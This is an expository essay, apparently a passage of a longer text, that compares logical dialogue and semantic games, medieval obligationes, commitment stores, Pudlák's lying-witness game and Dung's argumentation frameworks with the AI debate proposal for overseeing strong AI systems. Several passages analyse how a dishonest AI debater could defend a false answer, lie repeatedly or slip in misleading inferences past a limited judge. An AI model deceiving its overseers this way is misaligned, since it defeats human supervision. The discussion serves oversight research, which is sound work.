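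In *Dialogues, strategies, and intuitionistic provability* (1985), Felscher proved the general theorem that the proponent has a winning strategy for a thesis if and only if the thesis is provable in intuitionistic logic. His proof gives procedures for turning any winning strategy into a proof and any proof into a winning strategy. Krabbe counts Lorenz's 1961 dissertation as the first attempt at such a result and lists several more from the 1970s and early 1980s, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards Felscher's proof as the first that was both correct and complete. Felscher did not use ranks and allowed endless plays, so his games lack the guarantee that every play ends, which Lorenzen had originally wanted. Nicolas Clerbout proved a matching theorem for classical logic in 2014, for games with ranks.

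Krabbe's own, shorter proof shows why winning strategies correspond to proofs. Suppose the opponent has stated "A implies B" and the proponent's strategy is to attack it by stating A. The opponent can attack A or answer with B, and a winning strategy must cover both replies. The part that covers the attack on A yields a proof of A from what the opponent has stated so far. The part that covers the answer B yields a proof of whatever the proponent still has to defend, using B as an extra premise. Since B follows from A and "A implies B", the two proofs combine into one that doesn't need the extra premise.

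Later logicians made the match between proofs and winning strategies even closer. Sørensen and Urzyczyn, in *Sequent Calculus, Dialogues, and Cut-Elimination*, studied a proof system with only two rules, modelled on the definition of dialogues. *Completeness Theorems for First-Order Logic Analysed in Constructive Type Theory* (2020) uses a system in which one rule corresponds to the proponent's defences and the other to the proponent's attacks, and the premises of each rule correspond to the opponent's possible replies. The paper shows that in such a system, a proof and a winning strategy have exactly the same structure.

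Not every set of dialogue rules yields a workable logic. If the proponent can win A and can win "A implies B", the proponent should also be able to win B. Alama uses the term *composition problem* for the question of whether this holds for a given set of rules. Anyone who changes the rules has to solve the problem again.

### Dialogues and semantic games

Hintikka described his own games as "of seeking and finding" and dismissed Lorenzen's as parlour games. *Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics* (Saarinen, 1981), written for a 1978 conference, largely accepted this charge. The players of a dialogue never deal with anything outside language. Even for "every" and "some" they choose names, whereas Hintikka's players choose objects. Saarinen therefore called the dialogue game a "half-semantic proof procedure". He did not mean this as a criticism, and he mentioned an advantage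 that the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller had seen in it. Defining validity through dialogues doesn't require the concept of an infinite set, while the usual definition refers to all possible structures.

Saarinen's main example is again "p or not p". In the semantic game, the verifier wins by choosing whichever half is true in the structure. A winning move always exists, but it depends on the structure, so a verifier who doesn't know whether p is true can only guess. In the classical dialogue, the proponent follows the same strategy whether or not p is true: say "not p", wait for the opponent to state p, and then repeat it.

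Games can define validity in two ways. With semantic games, a sentence is valid if *for every structure there is* a winning strategy for the verifier. With dialogues, it is valid if *there is* one strategy that works *for every structure*. For classical logic with "every" and "some", the two conditions pick out the same sentences, although the second looks much harder to meet, just as "there is a number larger than every number" is a much stronger claim than "for every number there is a larger one". Their equivalence follows from Clerbout's theorem, because a sentence has a classical tableau proof exactly when it is true in every structure.

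To argue without relying on facts, the proponent must be allowed to answer again. In a semantic game, every choice is final and the sentence only gets shorter, whereas a player in a dialogue can return to an earlier, longer statement, so special rules are needed to keep play from going on forever. Saarinen thought this difference reflects the games' purposes. Checking a sentence against the world naturally proceeds from the complicated to the simple, but there is no comparable reason to forbid repetition in an argument. He also complained that the dialogue tradition used no game trees or other specifically game-theoretic ideas, but logicians now routinely present winning strategies for dialogues as trees.

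Saarinen's contrast between the two kinds of game applies best to formal dialogues. Krabbe points out that in most of Lorenzen and Lorenz's texts, material dialogues, in which the players may appeal to facts, come first, and that one can define validity within them. A proponent's strategy in a material dialogue is *formal* if the proponent appeals to a fact only by copying a move of the opponent's. A thesis is valid exactly when the proponent has a formal winning strategy.

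Suppose p is "9 is prime" and the players use the classical rules. A proponent who knows some arithmetic can state "not p" and, when the opponent attacks with p, point out that 9 is 3 times 3. After the same attack, a proponent who knows no arithmetic can copy the opponent's p as an answer to the original question. Both strategies win, but only the second would still win if p were replaced by a true sentence. The same game can therefore define truth, if the proponent may use any winning strategy, and validity, if the proponent may only copy.

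This partly answers Hintikka, because a material dialogue does deal with the world. But the definition does not carry over directly to Hintikka's own games. The verifier there cannot copy anything in "p or not p", because play ends after one choice. Some recent dialogue games restore content in another way, by letting the opponent challenge atomic sentences.

### Copying a whole game

The formal rule lets the proponent copy single sentences. In *A game semantics for linear logic* (1992), the American logician Andreas Blass presented games in which a player can copy another player's moves through an entire game. He used them to interpret *linear logic*, a system by the French logician Jean-Yves Girard that tracks how often a premise is used. In ordinary logic, someone who has A may use it any number of times, but in linear logic "A implies B" means that one can get B by using A exactly once.

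In *Is game semantics necessary?*, Blass explains a approach in which A and B are themselves games, rather than sentences that facts make true or false, and the logical words build larger games out of them. Negation swaps the players' roles, as it does for Hintikka. "And" has two versions. In one, the opponent chooses A or B and the players play only that game. In the other, they play both games side by side. For "A implies B", the players also play two games. The proponent keeps the usual role in B but plays A with the roles reversed, and may switch between them at will.

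These games do not match linear logic exactly. For the version of "and" in which both games are played side by side, Blass had to decide who moves when, and he acknowledges that both of the reasonable rules he considers make more sentences valid than linear logic can prove. Samson Abramsky and Radha Jagadeesan, in *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic*, traced this to a special case in which one player must open both games at once, and they changed the rule. Blass's rules also cause a related problem when strategies are joined. *A Tale of Additives and Concurrency* explains that if someone has strategies for "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D", the resulting strategy for "A implies D" can depend on which two are joined first. This matters if strategies are to serve as proofs, because joining proofs in a different order should not produce a different proof.

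The strategy for "A implies A" is much simpler. The proponent plays the same game twice, in opposite roles, and can win by copying the opponent's moves from one game to the other. Abramsky illustrates this with chess in *Semantics of Interaction*. A novice plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against Nigel Short and White against Garry Kasparov. The novice waits for Short's opening move and plays it against Kasparov, then plays Kasparov's reply against Short, and so on. Both boards show the same game, so unless it is a draw, the novice wins on one of them without needing to know which moves are good.

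Abramsky then asks what happens if the novice has Black in two games against Short and White in one game against Kasparov. Short can open the two games with different moves, and the novice can pass only one of them on to Kasparov, so the novice has nobody to copy from in the other game against Short. In the same way, linear logic does not prove that A implies "A and A" when "and" means that both games are played, because a single A cannot be used twice.

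## Which older games dealt with lies, contradictions and arguments short of proof?

In a formal dialogue about "p or not p", players can't lie in any sense that matters, because nobody asks whether p is true. In real disputes, people lie, contradict themselves and often give reasons that fall short of proof. Several games, some centuries older than Lorenzen's, have rules for such disputes.

### Questioners and answerers

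Aristotle's *Topics*, written in the fourth century BC, describes contests between a questioner and an answerer, who defends a thesis. The questioner puts forward statements one at a time for the answerer to grant or deny, and tries to build an argument against the thesis from the answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, an audience might serve as judge.

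Uckelman (2012) explains in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages* that Aristotle distinguished contests of argument by their purpose. In a *dialectical* contest the two participants work together to find the truth, while in an *eristic* contest each only wants to win and will use any trick to do so. AI debate rewards debaters for winning, as an eristic contest does, but its designers hope that it will lead to the truth, which is the aim of a dialectical contest.

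Sometimes both parties knew from the start that the thesis was false. A good answerer then had to make any absurdity appear to result from the thesis rather than the answers. Medieval logicians developed this task into a separate discipline.

### Defending a falsehood without contradiction

In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, students of logic learned a form of disputation called *obligationes*, after the duties that one party accepts at the start. In the most common kind, the opponent proposes a starting claim, the *positum*, which is usually false. If the respondent accepts it, the opponent proposes more statements, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each one. When the opponent calls time, the two examine whether the respondent answered well.

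Walter Burley, writing at Oxford around 1302, gave what became the standard rules. The respondent must concede whatever follows from the positum together with the answers given so far, and must deny whatever conflicts with them. Burley called any other statement irrelevant. The respondent answers it according to the facts, or doubts it if they do not know them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modern example. The positum is "Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania". The opponent first proposes "Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line", the line along Pennsylvania's southern border. The positum leaves this open and it is true, so the respondent concedes it. The opponent then proposes "The capital of Pennsylvania is south of the Mason-Dixon Line". This is false, but it follows from the positum and the first answer, so the respondent must concede it too. If the opponent reverses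 the order, the respondent must deny both statements. The one about the capital now comes first, when it is irrelevant and false, so the respondent denies it. That denial and the positum together imply that Atlanta is not south of the line, so the respondent must deny the other statement as well.

The opponent can make the respondent concede any statement that is compatible with a false positum, however absurd. Suppose the positum is "Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania", and the opponent proposes "Either Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania, or Paris is in Spain". The first half is true, so the respondent must concede the whole statement. Together with the positum, it implies that Paris is in Spain, so the respondent must concede that too. Some scholars have read the obligationes as a theory of what would be the case if the positum were true, and this trick is one of the main objections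 to that reading.

The opponent can't force a contradiction, though, if the positum is possible and the respondent follows Burley's rules. The respondent concedes a statement that follows from the earlier answers and denies one that conflicts with them, and neither reply adds anything new. If a statement neither follows from the earlier answers nor conflicts with them, both "yes" and "no" are compatible with everything said before. So the answers stay consistent for as long as the questioning lasts. But the opponent can still trap a respondent who overlooks a consequence.

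The respondent is in much the same position as a dishonest AI debater, who has to defend a false answer under questioning. Burley's rules show that looking for contradictions will not catch a liar who reasons well enough. But the first falsehood leads to others, and by the second question the respondent has said something about Pennsylvania that anyone with a map can check. This does not count against the respondent, because both parties know that the positum is false, but in an AI debate a judge with a map could settle the matter at that point.

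Scholars disagree about whether obligationes were games with fixed rules. Wilfrid Hodges argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they were not. The medieval textbooks do state rules, but derive them from principles of sound reasoning, with the help of examples. Paul of Venice, for instance, defended one rule by pointing to the practice of great logicians, philosophers, geometers and theologians. A teacher could therefore discover a new rule, which makes no sense in a game like chess.

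Catarina Dutilh Novaes takes the opposite view in *Medieval Obligationes as Logical Games of Consistency Maintenance* (2005). She defines the game so that the respondent loses by conceding a contradictory set of statements, and the opponent loses if the respondent is still consistent when time runs out. On this definition, Burley's rules give the respondent a winning strategy whenever the positum is possible. In *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems* (2012), Uckelman also treats the disputations as bound by explicit rules, but finds it difficult to define a winning strategy for them.

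The medieval texts contain evidence for both readings. In the 1330s Roger Swyneshed proposed that only the positum should determine which statements are relevant, so that earlier answers no longer bind the respondent. Suppose the positum is "You are in Rome or you are running", and the respondent is sitting in Oxford. Under this rule the respondent concedes the positum, then "You are not in Rome" and "You are not running", because both are true and neither conflicts with the positum alone. The three answers cannot all be true, and Swyneshed accepted this. Robert Eland reported both the older rules and Swyneshed's and told the respondent to pick whichever he liked, which sounds like two players agreeing on a game. Ralph Strode, however, heatedly rejected parts of Swyneshed's theory, which makes more sense if he thought there was a correct way to answer. Perhaps medieval authors differed on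 the point, as modern ones do.

### A record for each speaker

Burley's respondent has to remember every earlier answer. In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin made keeping track of earlier answers part of the rules. He studied fallacies as faults in a conversation, so he needed to know what each speaker was committed to at each point. Uckelman notes that Hamblin named the obligationes as an inspiration and was the first modern author to try to formalise them.

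Hamblin gave each speaker a public record of commitments, which every move updates. If Ann says "The bridge is safe", the statement goes into her record. It also goes into Bob's, unless he objects or asks for a reason in his next turn. Bob can remove a statement from his record by saying that he is not committed to it. If two statements in Ann's record plainly contradict each other, Bob may demand that she resolve the conflict. A listener can check the records without knowing what the speakers believe, because they depend only on the speakers' moves.

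In *From Axiom to Dialogue* (1982), Else Barth and Erik Krabbe rebuilt Lorenzen's dialogues as a way for two people to settle a difference of opinion. The opponent begins with a list of concessions and doesn't have to prove them. The proponent has to defend the thesis using those concessions. So the proponent bears the burden of proof, but can meet it with unproved premises.

Douglas Walton and Krabbe developed this further in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They studied *persuasion dialogues*, in which each party tries to convince the other from premises the other accepts. Unlike Lorenzen, they separated two kinds of commitment. Someone who *asserts* a statement must give a reason for it if challenged, while someone who *concedes* a statement only lets the other party use it. Suppose Bob challenges Ann's claim that the bridge is safe, and she replies that it passed an inspection in May.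 Bob may concede the inspection and still ask why that shows the bridge is safe now. Ann then has to defend that step, but no longer has to defend the inspection.

Walton and Krabbe also asked when a speaker may take something back. A ban on retraction makes people afraid to concede anything, while unlimited retraction lets them escape every refutation. They described permissive dialogues, in which a speaker may retract a commitment but may have to give up others too, and rigorous dialogues, close to Lorenzen's, in which a speaker cannot retract concessions. A permissive dialogue can contain a rigorous one, so the parties can use the strict rules for a single point and the looser rules for the rest.

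The transcript of an AI debate is also a record of what each debater has said, but in the original proposal the judge has to notice any contradictions. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggested explicit rules for tracking commitments. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, before a judge who can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other answers that it is a collar on a white cat. The debate continues until one of them contradicts their own answer or an earlier commitment, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to test, such as that a certain pixel is white.

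For this to work, Kovařík and Carey write, a debate needs "effect rules", which specify how each new argument changes the debaters' commitments. They took the term from a 2006 survey of persuasion dialogues by the Dutch argumentation researcher Henry Prakken. Uckelman used the survey's framework to model the obligationes. Kovařík and Carey did not write out a set of effect rules. They suggested a network of linked probabilities as one way to relate the commitments to each other, but warned that such networks take a lot of computation and are difficult to obtain.

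They expect consistency to favour the debater who describes the world as it is. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the liar did worse when it had to commit to one wrong digit, which fits this expectation. But the debaters in that experiment were limited in what they could say. If debaters can say anything, Burley's respondent is a reason for caution, and most of the benefit probably comes from commitments that lead to something the judge can test.

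### Catching a lying witness

In "Proofs as Games" (2000), the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák based a game on a questioner who knows that a witness's story can't be true but has trouble proving it to a jury. The witness maintains several claims that cannot all be true. The questioner asks about particular facts and records the answers, but the record has limited space, so the questioner sometimes has to erase an answer. The witness may then answer the same question differently (Atserias 2026, *Hard Clique Formulas for Resolution*). The questioner wins when the answers in the record directly contradict one of the claims.

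Suppose the witness claims that Anna, Ben and Clara each slept in one of two rooms and that no two of them shared a room. If the record has space for three answers, the questioner can ask where each of them slept, and two of the answers must name the same room. If it has space for only two, the witness can go on lying forever, because the record will never show two people in the same room. For example, if the record says that Anna was in room 1 and Ben in room 2, the questioner has to erase one of these answers before asking about Clara. If the questioner erases Anna's room, the witness puts Clara in room 1. If the questioner then erases Ben's room and asks about Anna again, the witness moves Anna to room 2.

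A questioner with enough memory can certainly win this game, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the interesting question is how much memory the questioner needs. Using less memory can require more questions. Suppose the witness claims that a painting hung in her house on day 0 and was gone on day 1000, and that it was never there one day and gone the next. The questioner can ask about each day in turn and keep only the last two answers, but this may take 1,001 questions. Or the questioner can ask about days 0 and 1000, then about the day halfway between them, and keep halving the period in which the painting must have disappeared. This takes at most 12 questions, but the questioner must keep three answers at a time.

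The game also measures the size of proofs in a system called *resolution*, which Pudlák (2025) describes in *Proofs, computational complexity, and games*. Each line of a proof is a claim that at least one of several simple statements is true. If one line contains x and another contains "not x", the resolution rule allows a new line with everything else in the two lines. The proof is complete when it reaches an empty line, which is a contradiction.

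In the case of the two rooms, suppose the record has Anna in room 1 and Ben in room 2. The next question is about Clara, and both answers lose, because room 1 conflicts with Anna and room 2 with Ben. Resolution combines the lines "Anna or Clara was not in room 1" and "Ben or Clara was not in room 2" in the same way. Clara was in one room or the other, so she drops out, leaving "Anna was not in room 1 or Ben was not in room 2", which is the negation of the record. Four more steps of this kind complete the proof. Each record in a winning strategy corresponds to a line of the proof that rules out its answers all being true, and the proof runs from the end of the game back to the beginning.

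Several measures of a proof therefore have a counterpart in the game:

| In the game | In the resolution proof |
|---|---|
| number of different records the questioner may need | number of lines |
| most answers in the record at one time | most statements in one line, to within one |
| most questions needed, if the questioner erases nothing | longest chain of steps |

The first match is in Atserias, and the other two are in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026). *The complexity of proving that a graph is Ramsey* (2013) adds that the questioner needs at most one more space than the longest line has statements. For example, the proof about the two rooms needs lines with two statements, and the questioner needed three spaces. If every proof must contain a long enough line, every proof must also have many lines.

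These games let logicians show that some lies are very hard to expose. In *Formal Proofs and their Lengths VI*, a set of exercises based on Pudlák's paper, the witness claims in effect that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes with no two in the same hole. This is obviously false, but a questioner who may ask only whether a given pigeon sits in a given hole needs a number of records that grows exponentially with n. Atserias used the game for a less obvious kind of false claim, that a network of n points contains k points all joined to each other. For some networks without such a group, every resolution proof that no such group exists has at least about n to the power ck lines, for some fixed number c. This is large even for moderate k, and has the same general form as the work of checking every group of k points.

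Pudlák's questioner plays the same role as an AI debater who cross-examines an opponent before a judge able to recognise only plain contradictions. The game also defines exactly how hard it is to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues' central claim depends on this difficulty. The pigeon example suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on what the questioner may ask, since a question about totals would expose the lie at once. This supports Kovařík and Carey's view that debaters should be able to make high-level claims. An important difference is that Pudlák's witness starts with claims that contradict each other, while a false answer in an AI debate need not contain a contradiction.

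Pudlák and the American logician Samuel Buss had earlier worked on a similar game. *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege* retells it with two characters. Sam the Spoiler claims to know a case in which a logical law fails, and Pavel the Prover tries to expose him with yes-or-no questions.

### A liar with a limited number of lies

A lie can also do damage without any contradiction, because the listener can't tell which answer to trust. In a game named after Ulam, one player thinks of a number in a given range and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to a fixed number of times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the second player can always win, so what matters is how many questions it takes.

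With the numbers from 0 to 7 and no lies, three questions are enough, one for each binary digit. If the first player may lie once, five questions are too few. For each of the eight numbers, the player may have lied on one of the five questions or not at all, which makes 8 × 6 = 48 cases. Five yes-or-no answers can form only 32 patterns, so two cases with different numbers must produce the same answers. Six questions are enough if the second player asks for the three digits and then asks, for each pair of digits, whether they are equal. The truthful answers for any two numbers differ in at least three places, so even after one lie the answers fit only one number.

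A judge who gets a few wrong answers from the debaters, or makes a few mistakes in checking them, is in a similar position to the player asking the questions, and can correct for these errors by asking more questions. But this works only if the number of errors is limited. Without a limit, the first player could think of 3 and answer every question as if the number were 5. A dishonest debater can likewise lie any number of times.

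### Arguments that stand until someone answers them

Most arguments about practical matters hold only until somebody finds an objection. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to determine which arguments survive when many of them conflict. Each of his *argumentation frameworks* consists of a collection of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which, and leaves out what the arguments are about.

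The holiday debate from Irving and colleagues' paper fits into such a framework with three arguments:

- A: Go to Bali, because it is warm.
- B: The passport will not arrive in time for Bali.
- C: An expedited service takes only two weeks.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Under the most cautious of Dung's standards, we accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject every argument that an accepted one attacks, and then accept any argument whose attackers are all rejected. We repeat these steps until nothing changes. Here we accept C because nothing attacks it, so we reject B and therefore accept A. This is much like working backwards from the end of a game.

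If someone attacks C with a fourth argument D, "The expedited service is closed this month", the result reverses. D stands, so C falls, B stands and A falls. Logicians call reasoning *non-monotonic* when adding a premise can overturn a conclusion, which never happens to a proof in ordinary logic.

Later researchers described a dialogue game for the cautious standard. The proponent states an argument, and the players take turns attacking the argument the other has just stated. Only the opponent may repeat an argument. A player who has no permitted move loses. In the framework with three arguments, the proponent states A, the opponent answers with B, and the proponent answers with C. The opponent has no reply and loses. If the framework also includes D, the opponent can answer C with D and wins.

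For any finite framework, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the cautious standard accepts the argument. If the standard accepts an argument, each of its attackers is attacked by an argument accepted at an earlier step. The proponent replies with one of those, moving back through the steps until the opponent has no attack left. If the standard does not accept the argument, at least one of its attackers is not attacked by any accepted argument. The opponent chooses that attacker, so any reply the proponent makes is also unaccepted, and the opponent can do the same again. Since the proponent may not repeat an argument, the proponent eventually runs out of replies.

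The ban on repetition decides the outcome when two arguments attack each other, such as a forecast of rain and a forecast of sun. The proponent states one forecast, the opponent answers with the other, and the proponent could reply only by repeating the first, which the ban forbids. So the cautious standard accepts neither forecast. Dung also defined more lenient standards, which accept an argument if it belongs to some set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together answer every attack on the set. Each forecast passes this test on its own, but they cannot belong to the same set because they attack each other.

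Dung's frameworks resemble the tree of points and counterpoints that Irving and colleagues described, and a single play of the dialogue game follows one path through the tree, as a debate does. Kovařík and Carey nevertheless considered the work on such frameworks less relevant to AI debate than Prakken's. One reason is that the work on frameworks focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, in which people can retract claims. The other reason, which seems more serious, is that a framework takes the arguments and their structure as given, while they wanted to study how arguments relate to the facts. In the holiday example, Dung's method assumes that C answers B. In an AI debate, the judge has to decide whether it does, since Bob may have invented the expedited service.

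## Which features of AI debate did the logical games already have?

The two logical games closest to AI debate are Hintikka's semantic game, which defines truth, and Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogue game, which defines validity. The table compares both with AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018.

| | Semantic game | Dialogue game | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | verifier and falsifier | proponent and opponent | two debaters, each with an answer of their own choosing |
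| Legal moves | choose half of a sentence, or an object from the domain | attack or defend an earlier statement, as its main logical word requires | make any short statement |
| What ends a play | the players reach an atomic sentence | a player has no permitted move | the debaters reach the limit on statements, or one of them resigns |
| Who settles the last claim | nobody: the structure makes it true or false | nobody: it is enough that the opponent has stated it | the judge |
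| What a winning strategy shows | the sentence is true in the structure, if the verifier has the strategy | the thesis is valid, if the proponent has the strategy | its owner can win over this judge, whatever the other debater says |

In the logical games, the main logical word of a statement determines how a player may challenge it. An AI debater may reply with anything, and the judge has to decide whether the reply matters. The last row shows a larger difference. Logicians have proved that the player defending a statement has a winning strategy in Hintikka's game exactly when the statement is true, and in Lorenzen's exactly when it is valid. In AI debate, the only link between winning and truth is the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the logical games and AI debate get from a large claim to a small one in similar ways.

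### The critic chooses what to examine

When a verifier defends "A and B", the falsifier chooses which half the game continues with. The opponent in a dialogue game does the same by asking for one half. If "A and B" is false, at least one half is false, and a critic who knows which one can choose it.

Irving and colleagues apply this rule to ordinary arguments, so a debater who makes several points loses if the other debater refutes just one. In competitive debating between people, speakers instead lose marks for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspect human judges may find their rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows the weak one was misleading, the judge may still be inclined to believe Bob.

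The rule lets a judge check very long computations, using the same halving as in the count of primes. If Alice announces what state a computer program will be in after a million steps, she must also announce its state after half a million, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on the half he picks, and after 20 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. In terms of the semantic game, Alice makes a "there is" move when she announces a midpoint state, and Bob makes an "and" move when he picks a half.

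This works because Alice's claim is true only if both halves are. If either of two reasons would be enough for a conclusion, refuting one still leaves the other. The logical games therefore let the defender choose in "A or B", and in the semantic game the defender can't change the choice later. AI debate has the same rule. In the debate about holidays, Alice proposed Alaska and Bob proposed Bali. If Alice now says "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues want Bob to win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. On this point AI debate resembles Hintikka's game and intuitionistic dialogues more than classical dialogues, in which the proponent may answer the same question a second time.

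The rule fits less well when several weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it claimed too much confidence in it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge and that experiments are needed to show whether these debates work.

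### Agreed claims need no check

In a formal dialogue, the proponent may repeat any atomic sentence that the opponent has stated, and nobody asks whether it is true. Irving and colleagues rely on agreement in a similar way when they imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the proof is wrong and names the lemma that contains the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows easily from an earlier theorem. After some more exchanges, four statements are left:

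1. A certain "free functor" is left adjoint to a "forgetful functor".
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. Nothing has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor of this kind.

Both debaters accept statements 1 to 3, but Alice calls statement 4 a lie. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that 4 follows from the other three, so Bob wins. Alice can't then reject the earlier statements one by one, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake was. The judge checks the form of an inference without knowing what its terms mean, which is also how inferences are checked in a formal dialogue. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

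Agreement can also replace a check of the facts. In Irving and colleagues' own version of the cat-or-dog debate, the debaters are people, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it is not, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal his pixel, he in effect admits that she is right. Irving and colleagues played this game only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play. Kovařík and Carey use the same reasoning to simplify their mathematical model, in which debaters reveal features of the world. They leave out false statements because the other debater could point out a lie, and the judge could then test that feature and penalise the liar.

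The semantic game has an implicit version of this rule. When the falsifier picks one half of "A and B", the players don't examine the other half in that play.

A false concession does no harm in a formal dialogue, because validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In a debate about facts, the judge may unknowingly draw a false conclusion from a false premise that both debaters accept. A debater's silence is therefore evidence for a claim only if that debater would have known if the claim were false and would have wanted to say so.

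### One short path through a large tree

A small formula shows how a single play can represent a tree of possible plays:

there is x, for every y there is z: (x or y) and (not y or z).

Each variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign values to the three variables, and the part after the colon is true for four of them.

This is a sentence for Hintikka's game on a domain with two objects, 0 and 1, if we read "x" as "x is 1". The verifier picks x, the falsifier picks y, and the verifier picks z. If the verifier picks x = 0, the falsifier can win by picking y = 0, which makes "x or y" false. So the verifier should pick x = 1, which makes "x or y" true whatever y is, and then pick z = y. Then "not y" is true if y is 0, and z is true if y is 1. The verifier wins in both cases, so the formula is true.

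It is also an example of AI debate in the model of 2018. Alice states x, Bob states y, Alice states z, and the judge sides with her if the part after the colon comes out true. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) = 1,

where q is the formula and H is the judge's verdict. The judge evaluates one assignment out of eight.

Hintikka's players would go on for a few more moves. If all three variables are 1, the falsifier might pick the half "not y or z", and the verifier would then pick "z". Play ends at the atomic sentence "z is 1", which is true. So if evaluating a whole assignment were too much for the judge, the debaters could continue until the judge had only one value to look up.

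A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, so one with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. If the players take turns choosing values, the verifier's strategy must cover 2⁵⁰ plays, about 10¹⁵, one for each way the falsifier could choose 50 values. Nobody could read such a strategy, but a single play has only 100 choices, and the judge checks a single assignment.

The judge does not need to follow the whole play. Irving and colleagues compare a judge who can keep only a few statements in mind to an amateur who watches a game of Go, checks that each move is legal and reads the final score. In theory such a judge is enough, though they suspect that real people with this limit would make more mistakes. Such a judge is enough in the semantic game for a similar reason. Once the players have filled in the names they chose, the sentence they have reached contains everything about the earlier moves that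 still matters.

### How hard it is to find the winner

Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory a solution needs as the input gets longer. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is *PSPACE-complete*, and so among the hardest in the class, if a computer can translate every other problem in PSPACE into it in polynomial time.

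Deciding who can win the game for a formula like the one above is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can try the values one after another and reuse its memory, storing only the current branch and the results so far at each level, although going through all the branches may take about 2ⁿ steps. It is among the hardest problems in PSPACE because of the halving trick. A program with s bits of memory can be in at most 2ˢ states, so it either stops within 2ˢ steps or repeats itself forever. About s rounds of naming a midpoint and picking a half are therefore enough to settle a claim about where it ends up, and these rounds can be written as a formula with alternating "there is" and "for every".

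Irving and colleagues take this theorem from a textbook by the computer scientist Michael Sipser and use it to measure how much debate adds to what the judge could do alone. They model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Without help, the judge can answer the questions in P. If one AI system can make a single statement, such as a proposed solution to a puzzle, the judge can answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further alternation between the debaters may let the judge answer more questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer all questions in PSPACE.

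Lorenzen's games are equally hard to decide when the thesis contains only "and", "or", "implies" and "not". The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the thesis is valid in intuitionistic logic, and the logician Richard Statman proved in 1979 that deciding this is PSPACE-complete. Deciding validity in classical logic is only coNP-complete. coNP is the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. For example, "p or q" is not classically valid because it is false when p and q are both false. This kind of proof cannot show that "p or not p" is invalid in intuitionistic logic, because the formula is true whether p is true or false.

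Letting players return to old attacks is the only change needed to turn intuitionistic dialogues into classical ones. It also makes the winner easier to determine, unless coNP and PSPACE are the same class, which few computer scientists expect but nobody has ruled out. In a sense, classical validity needs no real debate, since a critic who has a counterexample can refute a formula in one statement.

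The shared complexity is weaker evidence of kinship than it may seem, because perfect play in any competitive game with a polynomial limit on its length is in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues give Go with a limited number of turns as an example. The logical games can also go beyond PSPACE. If the domain is all the whole numbers and the sentences contain addition and multiplication, no algorithm can determine the winner of every semantic game. No algorithm can determine the winner of every dialogue about sentences with "every" and "some" either.

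### What optimal play and a reliable judge contribute

The theorem about PSPACE assumes that both debaters play optimally and that the judge makes no mistakes. Without optimal play, the result of a single debate may not match the truth. If Alice picks x = 1, Bob picks y = 1 and Alice carelessly picks z = 0, she loses a debate about a true formula. If both play optimally, the debater with a winning strategy wins, so the judge can learn the result of the whole tree from one path. Optimal play is a strong assumption because, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes, an argument may contain a flaw that the other debater cannot expose efficiently.

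The judge must be reliable for the outcome to show whether the formula is true. Suppose the judge evaluates seven of the eight assignments correctly but wrongly calls the formula false when all three variables are 1. Bob can now always win, even though the formula is true and Alice plays perfectly. He answers x = 0 with y = 0 and x = 1 with y = 1, and Alice then loses whichever z she chooses.

The theorem also lets us choose a judge who suits the problem, such as one who can evaluate "and", "or" and "not" for the formula. When a person judges a question about immigration policy, we have to work with the abilities that person has. Irving and colleagues therefore call their complexity results "analogies only". The results do show that a judge's lack of time or computing power need not prevent the judge from supervising much stronger systems.

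*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems' advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in having learned facts that people have not. The semantic game does not help a judge who lacks those facts, because it ends at an atomic sentence and someone has to know whether that sentence is true.

### Where the 2018 proposal came from

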